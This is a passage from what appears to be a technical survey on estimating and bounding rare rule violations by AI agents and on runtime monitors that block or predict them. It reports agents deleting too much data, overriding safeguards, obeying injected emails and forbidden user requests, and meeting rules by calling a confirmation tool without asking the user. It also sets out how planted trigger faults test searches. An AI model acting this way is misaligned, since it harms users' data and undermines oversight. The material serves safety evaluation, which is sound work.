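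*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives tight upper bounds from tests in which the agent never passes any milestone. Suppose there are three stages, with pass probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the agent never passes in 1,000 runs at each. This result has at least a 5% chance only when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ is at most about 0.003. The product of three numbers with that sum is largest when each is 0.001, so at 95% confidence the chance of passing all three stages in a row is at most one in a billion. This meets the company's limit with 3,000 runs instead of three billion.

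The saving depends on two assumptions. The agent must have no way to skip a stage, and its chance of passing a stage in use, whatever has happened before, must never exceed its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the test does not check the second assumption. They also show that it isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average, because a hidden factor can make every stage succeed or fail together. The agent that decides the approval rule no longer applies is an example. It has about a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean runs, and the company would then accept a bound a million times too low. The bound is therefore no more reliable than the evidence for the second assumption, and testing that assumption directly at these rates could take as many runs as the method saves.

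The bound also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. In one example, an agent faces four milestones and fails all ten runs at each. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its probability of completing all four is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results are enough to show this for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same results are enough for only ten attempts.

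When completion is rare, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case but multiplies it by 16 in the second, because each of the four milestones gets twice as many chances. An agent whose files persist between runs is closer to the second case, because a delete script that one run writes and abandons may still be on the disk when the next run begins.

### Markov chains and guided populations

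Dorman and colleagues also reuse parts of earlier runs, but without fixed levels. Their Markov chain sampler takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text so that, over many steps, each text τ appears with a frequency proportional to

P(τ) × exp(λ × s(τ)),

where s is a score and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores. They raise λ in steps, then combine the samples from all the settings and reweight them to recover the probabilities under the original model. With this way of making changes, the sampler needs only the model's texts, not its token probabilities.

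They tested it on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, using 100-token continuations of a sentence about a rhinoceros. One score came from a standard readability formula, and the other was the text's probability. Both the sampler and naive sampling generated roughly 400 million tokens per score. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million texts but few or none with extreme scores, while the sampler covered the whole range and estimated densities several orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could.

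Its estimates in the far tails are much less certain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that the results are probably the right order of magnitude, but they had no independent value to check them against.

The samples also showed how the model produces unreadable text. Many of the least readable texts repeated a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave this repetition a high probability. Samples of real failures could similarly help a developer learn how they happen, even if the estimated probability were poor.

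In the comparison mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues tested the sampler on five words whose probabilities in ten-token GPT-2 outputs were already known. They let it evaluate 128,000 texts per word, but it recorded no events for words with probabilities below about one in 100,000. By their accounting, it used 1.38 times as much computation as their own method, Iterative Unalignment, including training.

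| True probability | Share of sampled texts with the word | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 | 0.74 in 100,000 |
| 1.8 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 in 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 0 | 0 |

Chains can pass the standard convergence check without ever finding the event, so a tester may not notice the failure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Yang and colleagues used the same λ settings for every word. The two words the sampler did find appeared only 1.7 and 5.8 times as often as normal, so it might have found more with stronger settings.

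Agents would be harder to test this way in practice, because cutting a trajectory at a random point means restoring the environment as it was at that point, so the tester would need a saved state for every step. Dorman and colleagues also note that a property with few non-zero values needs a smoother substitute score. The property "deleted important data" would need one for the same reason.

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many unfinished texts in parallel. At intervals it copies the promising ones, drops others and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate correct. A trained guide can identify the promising texts by predicting how likely each is to lead to the event. But training the guide on a yes-or-no event requires examples of that event.

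Yang and colleagues avoided training a guide by sampling two tokens ahead from each unfinished text and checking how likely the target word was. Over ten words with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, this method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying had filled the population with texts descended from a few beginnings. A trained guide might do better, but copying could reduce the variety of its texts in the same way.

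### Splitting inside the model

Progress is easier to measure when the event is a single next token. A model outputs the token with the highest score, so the gap between the target's score and the best competing score shows how close the target came to being the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, uses this gap to define the levels for splitting.

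GA-AMLS works on the values in the model's last layer instead of on text. It fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the values from ordinary inputs and draws a population of points from it. At each level, it discards the points where the target's score is furthest below the top score, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly, rejecting any move that falls below the level. It stops when the target has the highest score, and the estimate is the product of the shares of points that passed each level.

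The tests used Wu and Hilton's small models and random inputs, with target tokens whose probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton's searches over inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned estimates of zero. Their activation method, QLD, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS estimates were centred more closely on the true values, though they varied more from token to token.

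Comparing these methods requires a score that can handle an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's cannot. For an estimate q of a true probability p, the new rule gives the penalty

p^(α−2) × the integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The tiny constant ε keeps the penalty finite when q is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Leaving out ε, the penalties for tenfold errors are:

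| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

With α at 2 and no ε, this is Wu and Hilton's score. With α at 1.5 and the value of ε used in the tests, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event gets a penalty of about 30.

The best method depends on α. With equal penalties, GA-AMLS was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly overestimates. A company deciding on a release has reason to prefer the second scoring, but QLD's tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that any given estimate is high enough. The paper warns that GA-AMLS estimates are not certified bounds. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, and some points the search reaches may not correspond to any possible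 input. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A reference probability of one in a billion is based on about four observed cases, so its relative error is nearly 50%.

### A mixed population of users

Wang and colleagues apply their version of subset simulation to a model that serves both attackers and ordinary users. If a share η of runs come from attackers, the overall violation probability is

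p = η × p_attack + (1 − η) × p_ordinary.

They assume that the second term is negligible. In their experiment, which involves no tools, one model repeatedly rewords harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over up to 20 turns, and another judges whether the answers are harmful. Attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, so with η at one in 1,000, an estimated 5 to 25 in every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful answer.

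For values of η from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. This doesn't show that the method is precise for rare events, because each reference value is just the measured attack success rate multiplied by an assumed η. Attacks succeed often enough to measure that rate directly with a few hundred attempts, so the rarity comes entirely from η. The reference values also have an average uncertainty of 27.9% either way, so they can't establish that the estimates are within 2.6% of the truth.

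The method also relies on labelled examples of the attack being tested. Its learned score picks out answers that look like failures, and a correction factor converts their frequency into the frequency of real failures. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old factor, the error was about 42%. When they recalculated the factor with labels from the new attack, the error fell to 2.9%.

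The formula is still useful for the office agent. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains the attack email described earlier, which makes the agent delete records three times in ten. Attacks then contribute three violations per million runs, 3,000 times the company's limit, however well the agent behaves with everyone else. The term for ordinary users has to be measured separately, because with a limit of one in a billion we can't assume it is negligible.

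Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops at an early level. Provided the estimate at each level is not too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the running product ever reaches 20 times the true probability of reaching that level. This guarantee limits only overestimation, although they describe the reported probability in their appendix as a valid upper bound. Dividing the final estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on the risk, and the true probability could be far above the estimate if the score misses some kinds of failure.

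## Adversarial search and proven lower bounds

Unlike splitting, an adversarial search looks for violations without tracking how often the real agent would produce each run. It needs a space to search, such as the wording of tasks, the tools' replies or the random numbers behind the agent's choices, and a score for how close each run came to a violation. It returns specific runs in which the agent broke the rule.

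*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for testing systems such as aircraft and cars: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search for either of the first two can't estimate that probability by itself, but with some extra information, the failures it finds can give a lower bound on it.

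### Finding the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure of an aircraft system. Their search program controls everything random in a simulator, such as how the pilots steer when they have no instructions. It learns from these rewards:

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s
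- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends safely, where d measures how far it was from failing

The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole run, so the program favors likely failures over unlikely ones. Without that term, it might return collisions that no system could prevent, such as one caused by an oncoming car swerving at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations of each, and found a near collision in 18. Random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search.

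The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search gave each encounter 2,000 chances to go wrong and steered it towards failure. Mainly for that reason, it is about 1,000 times higher than the rate for a later version of ACAS X, which had near collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in a simulated test of about six million.

The method can also compare two systems. Over 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, and a search for the reverse found 39. A developer could similarly look for violations that an update to an agent introduces.

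For the office agent, the disturbances could be the tools' replies. A timeout with probability 1/100 has a log probability of −4.6, so the search would rank a deletion that follows one timeout above a deletion that needs three. The developer would also have to define d, which is as hard as choosing a progress score for splitting.

### Searching for accidents in computer-use agents

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for ordinary instructions that lead agents to do harm by accident. Their method, AutoElicit, starts from tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer:

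1. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task and slightly changes the instruction to make it more likely. Other models reject changes that are unrealistic or that ask for the harm.
2. The agent carries out the new instruction.
3. One model summarises the run from screenshots, and another judges whether the agent did harm.
4. If it did not, a model rewrites the instruction using the record of earlier attempts, and the agent tries again. The search allows up to ten rounds.

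The researchers generated 361 starting instructions from 66 tasks. In one case, the user wanted a restricted account, but the agent enabled password logins for the whole server. Vague clean-up requests led agents to delete too much, which is the office agent's main risk.

The table shows how often the search reached a harmful run, as a share of the starting instructions tested.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
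|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

For Haiku, about one starting instruction in ten led to harm that the judging model rated high or critical. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one rewrite.

Some of these successes are doubtful. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the flagged harms they checked. In a follow-up with Opus on 30 of the most severe operating-system cases, the judging model flagged 28 and the reviewers confirmed 17. The reviewers also checked 50 runs labelled harmless and agreed with 98% of the labels.

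For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original instruction caused no harm in five runs, which they call a 0% baseline. But five clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the probability of harm. A task that causes harm in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing this filter. If it passes, it has a 65% chance of causing harm at least once in ten more runs, even if rewording the instruction has no effect. So rewording may not explain every success. They did not apply the filter to Opus, so its higher figures are not directly comparable.

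The faults occur in more than one model. The researchers ran 117 confirmed instructions three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once.

Other scenario generators add pressure from a simulated user. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 scenarios around 16 kinds of failure and ran 12 agents on them, for a total of 25,728 runs. In one scenario, the user pressed an agent to close a building permit, and it did so although the records showed that a safety reinspection was still pending. A language model judged 47.1% of all runs unsafe. The unsafe share ranged from under 10% for two Claude models to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the test can separate safer agents from riskier ones. But every scenario was designed to contain a hazard, so 47.1% doesn't estimate how often agents fail in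 real use.

### What a found failure means

If attackers can choose the input, one bad input is enough to show that the worst case is bad. If an email makes the office agent delete records in 30% of runs, the highest p(x) is at least 30%.

After a search finds an input, the developer has to measure its success rate on fresh runs, because a search picks out lucky results. Suppose a search tries 1,000 inputs ten times each, and every input has a true success rate of 10%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one input will succeed five or more times out of ten.

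A developer who finds an input that causes an accident cannot estimate how often the accident will happen without knowing how often that input occurs in use. AutoElicit checks that its instructions are realistic, but customers may send a realistic instruction daily or never.

A company can use recorded traffic to turn a failure found by search into a lower bound on the violation probability, with few runs of the agent. Suppose a search shows that vague clean-up requests make the office agent delete records. The company then draws a million new tasks at random from its logs, finds ten such requests among them, and runs the agent once on each. Five of the ten runs end in an unapproved deletion. The company can count this as at least five violations in a million tasks, because running the other 999,990 could only add more. The Clopper-Pearson calculation gives a 95% lower bound of about two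 in a million on the violation probability. Ten runs are enough to stop the release, provided that the logged tasks resemble future ones and the test tools behave like the real ones.

### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for near collisions and found none in 82 of them. They point out that they can't tell whether a near collision was impossible in those encounters or the search missed one. A search can rule out a failure only if it covers every possibility, which is impossible for an agent that reads open-ended text.

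The developer can't apply the rule of three to a search's clean runs, because the search did not draw them from the deployment distribution. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches often settle on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the worst, and leave the rest unexplored. Other failures may therefore remain after the developer fixes the one the search found.

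One way to measure a search's power is to give it an agent with known faults. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, where they tested a driving program that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Both of their search methods found collisions that resulted from this weakness. Lee and colleagues' search of encounters between three aircraft also found a coordination fault that the developers of ACAS X already knew about. These results are encouraging, but each concerns a single known fault.

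A stronger test would use many planted faults. The company could train 20 copies of the office agent, each to delete records in response to a different trigger, and hide the triggers from the people running the search. If they find all 20, the search's detection rate for faults of this kind is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. If the company had put the probability that the real agent has such a fault at 50%, a search that found nothing would lower it to about 12%, assuming an 86% detection rate.

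This figure is the chance that a fault exists, not the chance of a violation per run. It also applies only to faults that are about as easy to find as the planted ones. A search that finds every fault triggered by a vague request could still miss the agent that deletes records when it sees the date 1 January 2032. Planting a few faults that depend on an exact date would reveal this weakness.

### Adding up exact probabilities

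For text, a tester can calculate exactly how much each violating answer adds to the violation probability. The probability of an answer to a fixed prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A single sample can't produce two different answers, so the probabilities of distinct answers add. The total for any set of distinct violating answers is therefore a lower bound on the violation probability for that prompt, and it needs no confidence level.

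Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers in a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. To guide the search, they first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average internal activations for the two groups gives a "harmful" direction, v. The search then gives each unfinished answer y the score

f(y) = [b/length(y) + the sum over layers of cos(v, r(y))] × P(y).

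Here r(y) is the model's activation at a layer, cos measures how closely it points along v, P(y) is the probability of the answer so far, and the constant b encourages exploration of short answers. The search repeats three steps:

1. It takes the unfinished answer with the highest score and generates its K most likely next tokens.
2. If adding a token makes the answer a violation, it adds the answer's probability to the lower bound and stops extending it.
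3. Otherwise it keeps the longer answer as a candidate.

This takes half of the computing budget. The other half goes to extending promising answers by repeatedly adding the most likely token, up to 128 tokens. Because the rule is a safety property, the method can count an answer as soon as it violates the rule. The score affects only which answers the search finds, so even a poor score doesn't make the bound wrong.

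The table compares the method with a 95% sampling interval for the same nominal budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The prompts are requests that the models should refuse. All results use temperature 1 and K = 10.

| Model and request | Share of sampled answers flagged | Sampling interval | Tree-search lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, request A | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, request B | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
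| Llama 3.1 8B, request B | 0 | 0 to 6.4% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request C | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request D | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, sampling found no violations, so its lower bound is zero, while the tree search proves that the probability is positive. A positive probability alone means little, because a model sampled at temperature 1 gives almost any text some tiny probability. A lower bound is useful for a release decision only if it exceeds the allowed limit. If the limit were one in a billion, the second bound would be high enough to justify stopping a release, but the first and third would not.

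Sampling did far better in the last two rows. For request C, sampling's lower bound is nearly six million times higher than the tree search's. Flagged answers were common but probably spread over many wordings, each with a tiny probability, and the search had added up only a few of them.

The bound also depends heavily on which answers the search reaches. For Llama 3.1 8B and request B, raising K from 10 to 20 increased the bound from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

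### Weak points of the bound

In most of these experiments, the checker flags any answer that contains a word from a short list. It flagged answers that warned against a crime and then named a common networking program. The bound therefore applies to the chance that the model mentions a listed word, which may be much higher than the chance of a harmful answer. People could read the flagged answers and remove the harmless ones, but they would be judging unfinished text, so they should keep an answer only if every possible continuation would be harmful.

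The search also uses top-K sampling, which keeps only the K most likely tokens at each step and scales up their probabilities to add to 1. The resulting sum is a correct lower bound if the deployed product uses the same top-K setting, but it may exceed the full model's true violation probability. For example, if the ten most likely tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, scaling them up makes a 128-token answer about 700 times as likely as it is under the full model. A tester who wants a bound for the full model can search the same branches but multiply the original token probabilities.

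As printed, the pseudocode for the second half of the search doesn't remove an answer after counting it. Code that follows it exactly could count the same violation twice, which would invalidate the bound.

The comparison with sampling is also somewhat unfair, because the 1,000-token budget doesn't include the computation needed to score the candidates. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that each step of the search can require running the model on all K candidates.

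### Bounding both sides

Nazeri and colleagues' tree search gives no upper bound because it does not track the probability it has left unexplored. BEAVER gives both bounds by dividing the total probability among answers that violate the rule, answers that satisfy it, and text it has not yet resolved. The probability of a violation is at least the first amount and at most the sum of the first and third.

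In an invented example, a user asks a model for a command that lists files. After eight calls to the model, BEAVER has found a file-deleting answer that the model gives with probability 9%, and acceptable answers with a total probability of 58%. The other 33% is unresolved, so the violation probability is between 9% and 42%. BEAVER also treats the probability of discarded tokens as unresolved, which keeps both bounds valid for the full model.

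Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, using two models and 50 prompts from each of two tests, one for insecure code and one for toxic text. BEAVER proved a violation probability above 10% for 92 of the 200 combinations of model and prompt, and the earlier method did so for 51. This doesn't show that BEAVER would be better at finding rare violations, because it explores the most likely text first and, in these tests, could stop once every unresolved piece had a probability of at most one in 1,000. A one-in-a-million violation could remain in the unresolved pieces, but a search guided by the harmful direction might find it.

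The upper bound shrinks slowly as the number of model calls grows. For toxic text from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with answers limited to 32 tokens, an average of 82 calls per prompt left 27% of the probability unresolved, and about 4,070 calls, 50 times as many, left 18%. This method is far from achieving an upper bound near one in a billion, even for short answers.

A model's reported probabilities can vary slightly between runs of the same test. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their test, these variations changed the classification of 3 to 6 prompts out of 300.

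### What the method would need for tool calls

Nobody has used these tree searches on an agent that calls tools over a long run. Doing so would require restorable environments, as splitting does, and the probability of every token, as importance sampling does. The checker would also have to recognise a violation partway through a run.

The tools' replies need probabilities too, but a lower bound on each is enough. Suppose at least 1 in 1,000 tasks is to tidy the customer list, and the approval service times out in at least 1 in 200 of those runs. If the search proves that the agent then deletes records with probability at least 10%, the overall probability of a violation is at least 1 in 2 million.

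Long reasoning is a bigger obstacle. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens before the forbidden call and each token has a probability of 90%, that exact run has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The search would need to add up around 10³⁷ such runs to prove a violation probability of at least one in a billion. Sampling avoids this problem because it counts a violation however the agent words its reasoning.

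A tester could sample the reasoning and search only the tool call that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues did something similar with two reasoning models that wrote text and code. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a violation in the final answer after each chain. The bounds are exact for each sampled chain, but any claim about all chains again needs a confidence level. For an agent, this method would save runs only if the reasoning often left the forbidden call unlikely but possible. If a rare line of reasoning makes the call certain, the tester still has to sample that reasoning to find the violation.

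## Runtime monitors and enforcement

The methods so far only measure how often the agent breaks a rule. A developer can also put a program between the agent and its tools to refuse any call that would break the rule. If the program blocks every unapproved database deletion, customers are protected from such deletions however often the agent attempts them. The developer then has to show that the program works and that no deletion can bypass it. Most of the experiments below test agents that call tools. Violations are common in these experiments, so the results show how the mechanisms work but can't confirm very low violation rates.

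### Observing, predicting and blocking

A monitor that reads the database log detects a deletion only after the record is gone. It can then alert someone, stop the run or restore a backup, but it can't prevent the violation. A predicting monitor estimates how likely the run is to end in a violation and intervenes when the risk gets too high. This lets it act early, but its estimate can be wrong. An enforcing monitor holds each tool call, checks it against the rule, and releases it only if the rule allows it.

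Developers can mistake a monitor that only observes tool calls for one that can stop them. Ferrando points out that software may report a call before it runs but be unable to stop it. Ferrando's monitor for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can hold calls to tools that the developer has wrapped, but can only observe the agent's other internal steps.

### One deletion request, step by step

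Suppose the approval service has approved deleting record 17, and the office agent asks to delete record 42. The rule requires an earlier approval for the same record.

1. **Intercept.** A wrapper around the delete tool receives the call and holds it, so nothing reaches the database yet.
2. **Extract the propositions.** The monitor reads the record number from the call, which makes *delete(42)* true. It takes approvals from the approval service's log and ignores what the agent says about them.
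3. **Update the state.** The monitor's state is the list of approved records, which contains only 17. It tries the call on a copy of this state and finds that the rule would fail.
4. **Refuse.** The monitor drops the call, discards the copy and logs the attempt.
5. **Let the agent retry.** The agent receives a message that record 42 has no approval. If it requests and gets one, the list becomes 17 and 42, and the same call passes.

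ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, removes a refused call from the monitored history and gives the agent the rule that applied and instructions for what to do next.

Removing the refused call is important because the automata described earlier never leave the "Violated" state. If a refused attempt moved the monitor into that state, the monitor would refuse every later deletion, including approved ones. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from effects. The attempt stays in the audit log, while the monitor checks whether the next effect is acceptable given earlier effects. The company now has two violation probabilities, one for unapproved attempts and one for unapproved deletions, and only the deletions destroy customer data.

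The earlier rule that a notice to the account manager must follow each deletion is not a safety property, so blocking can't enforce it. ContrAgent reminds the agent of the outstanding notice and marks the run as a failure if the agent finishes without sending it.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, an enforcing monitor that can intervene while the model is still writing a call. Its rule language has five basic forms, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

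| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before | whenever the agent calls tool A, it has already called tool B |
| After | whenever the agent calls tool A, it later calls tool B |
| Seq | the run contains a call to A and a later call to B |
| Forall | every call to A meets a condition |
| Exists | at least one call to A meets a condition |

In slightly simplified notation, the office agent's rule would be

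Before(delete(record = r), True, approve(record = q), q = r and output = "granted").

"True" makes the rule apply to every deletion. The last part requires an approval for the same record and a reply of "granted", so an empty reply from the approval service would not count.

Rules can also use facts that don't appear in the run. For example, a retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The tool's developer writes a read-only function that looks up the original method, and the rule compares it with the method in the proposed call. A company that wants a fresh approval for every deletion could similarly use a function that checks whether an approval has been used, since "Before" alone lets one approval cover repeated deletions of the same record.

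Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic over the steps of the run. The deletion rule becomes

for every step t with a delete call, there is an earlier step t′ with an approve call, where record(t′) = record(t) and output(t′) = "granted".

Agent-C passes the rules, the calls made so far and the proposed call to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the run that would satisfy the rules. If none exists, the proposed call would create a bad prefix, and Agent-C refuses it. Agent-C releases a call only when Z3 finds such a continuation, so it also blocks the call if the check runs out of time.

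With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls the text as the model generates it. After the model writes a tool name, Agent-C checks the type of each argument. If Z3 rejects the finished call, Agent-C erases it back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty against repeating the rejected choice. After a set number of failures, it gives the agent an error message. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this method requires, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts again. Both versions enforce the same rules. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, erasing and resampling used up to 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again, and the agent completed 42% of the retail tasks instead of 37%.

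Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with three trials of each. The table shows the share of runs without Agent-C that followed the rules, and the share of runs with and without it that followed the rules and also completed the task.

| Model and domain | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
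|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, 100% of runs followed the rules in every row. The researchers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Claude carried out the forbidden request in 29% of retail runs without Agent-C, but no model did so in either domain with it.

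### What the 100% covers

The 100% is the share of runs whose recorded tool calls satisfied the rules the researchers wrote. It doesn't measure usefulness, since an agent would also score 100% if the monitor refused all its calls.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end with an "After" obligation outstanding, which get an error status. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' state, which is false if a manager withdraws an approval between Agent-C's check and the deletion.

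Given the theorem, the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof describes. They are weak statistical evidence about rare violations because each model was tested on only about 200 different tasks, including the adversarial ones. Counting each task once gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the violation probability, so any claim near one in a billion has to rest on the theorem and its assumptions.

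Whether a rule-following run is safe also depends on the evidence the rules accept. Some τ-bench rules require the user's confirmation, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool that records the user's approval. Because the tool only makes a record, an agent could call it without asking the user, and the run would still satisfy the rule and count towards the 100%.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

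Blocking the forbidden step may be too late if the harm has become unavoidable by then. A rule against collisions, for example, is of little use to a car that no longer has room to brake. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts violations from recorded runs:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
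2. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state in the recordings. If state i occurred nᵢ times, state j came next nᵢⱼ times, and kᵢ next states are possible, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ). Adding 1 keeps possible but unseen moves from getting a probability of zero.
3. During a new run, ProbGuard calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this falls below a threshold θ, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

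The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the office agent is either working normally or has prepared a delete command without approval. From normal work, it prepares such a command 5% of the time and otherwise finishes safely. Once it has prepared the command, it deletes the record 10% of the time, returns to normal work 60% of the time and finishes safely 30% of the time. If v is the chance of an eventual violation after preparing the command, then

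v = 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.05 × v, so v is about 10.3%.

The chance of staying safe falls from 99.5% during normal work to 89.7% after the agent prepares the command. With θ at 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene only then.

The table shows results for a GPT-4o-mini agent doing household tasks in simulation.

| ProbGuard's response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
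| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved much more of the work but resulted in more than five times as many unsafe runs.

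Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that uses no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With θ at 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and no safe run triggered a false alarm. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but every safe run triggered a false alarm.

If ProbGuard learns from enough recorded runs, its predicted probability is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. The researchers calculate that this takes between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the type of guarantee. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results above.

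An error of 10 percentage points is acceptable for deciding when to interrupt a risky run, but it is 100 million times the office agent's limit of one in a billion. The formula in step 2 is also too imprecise for such small probabilities. If a state occurs 30 times and has three possible next states, one of which never followed it, the formula gives the move to that unseen state a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. Without the added 1, the estimate would be zero. Thirty observations are too few to tell whether the true probability is one in a million or zero.

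The guarantee also assumes that the states contain everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose a state records that the office agent has prepared a delete command, but not whether it has approval. The agent has approval in 99% of the runs that reach this state, and in the other 1% it makes an unapproved deletion half the time. ProbGuard would assign all these runs a violation probability of 0.5% and never intervene at θ = 0.9, although the risk in the unapproved runs is 50%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by such coarse states.

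ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during deployment. If a new version of the office agent mistakes an empty reply for approval more often, the monitor will keep predicting the old version's risk. The monitor's warnings may also make its predictions less accurate, because an agent that has just read a warning may behave differently from the agent in the recordings.

### Temporal rules and simpler rules

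Kekatos and colleagues tested whether temporal rules, which are harder to write than a list of risky tools, also catch more violations. They used recorded attacks from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. No agent ran during the study, so the results show when a monitor would have raised an alarm but not what the agent would have done after a refusal.

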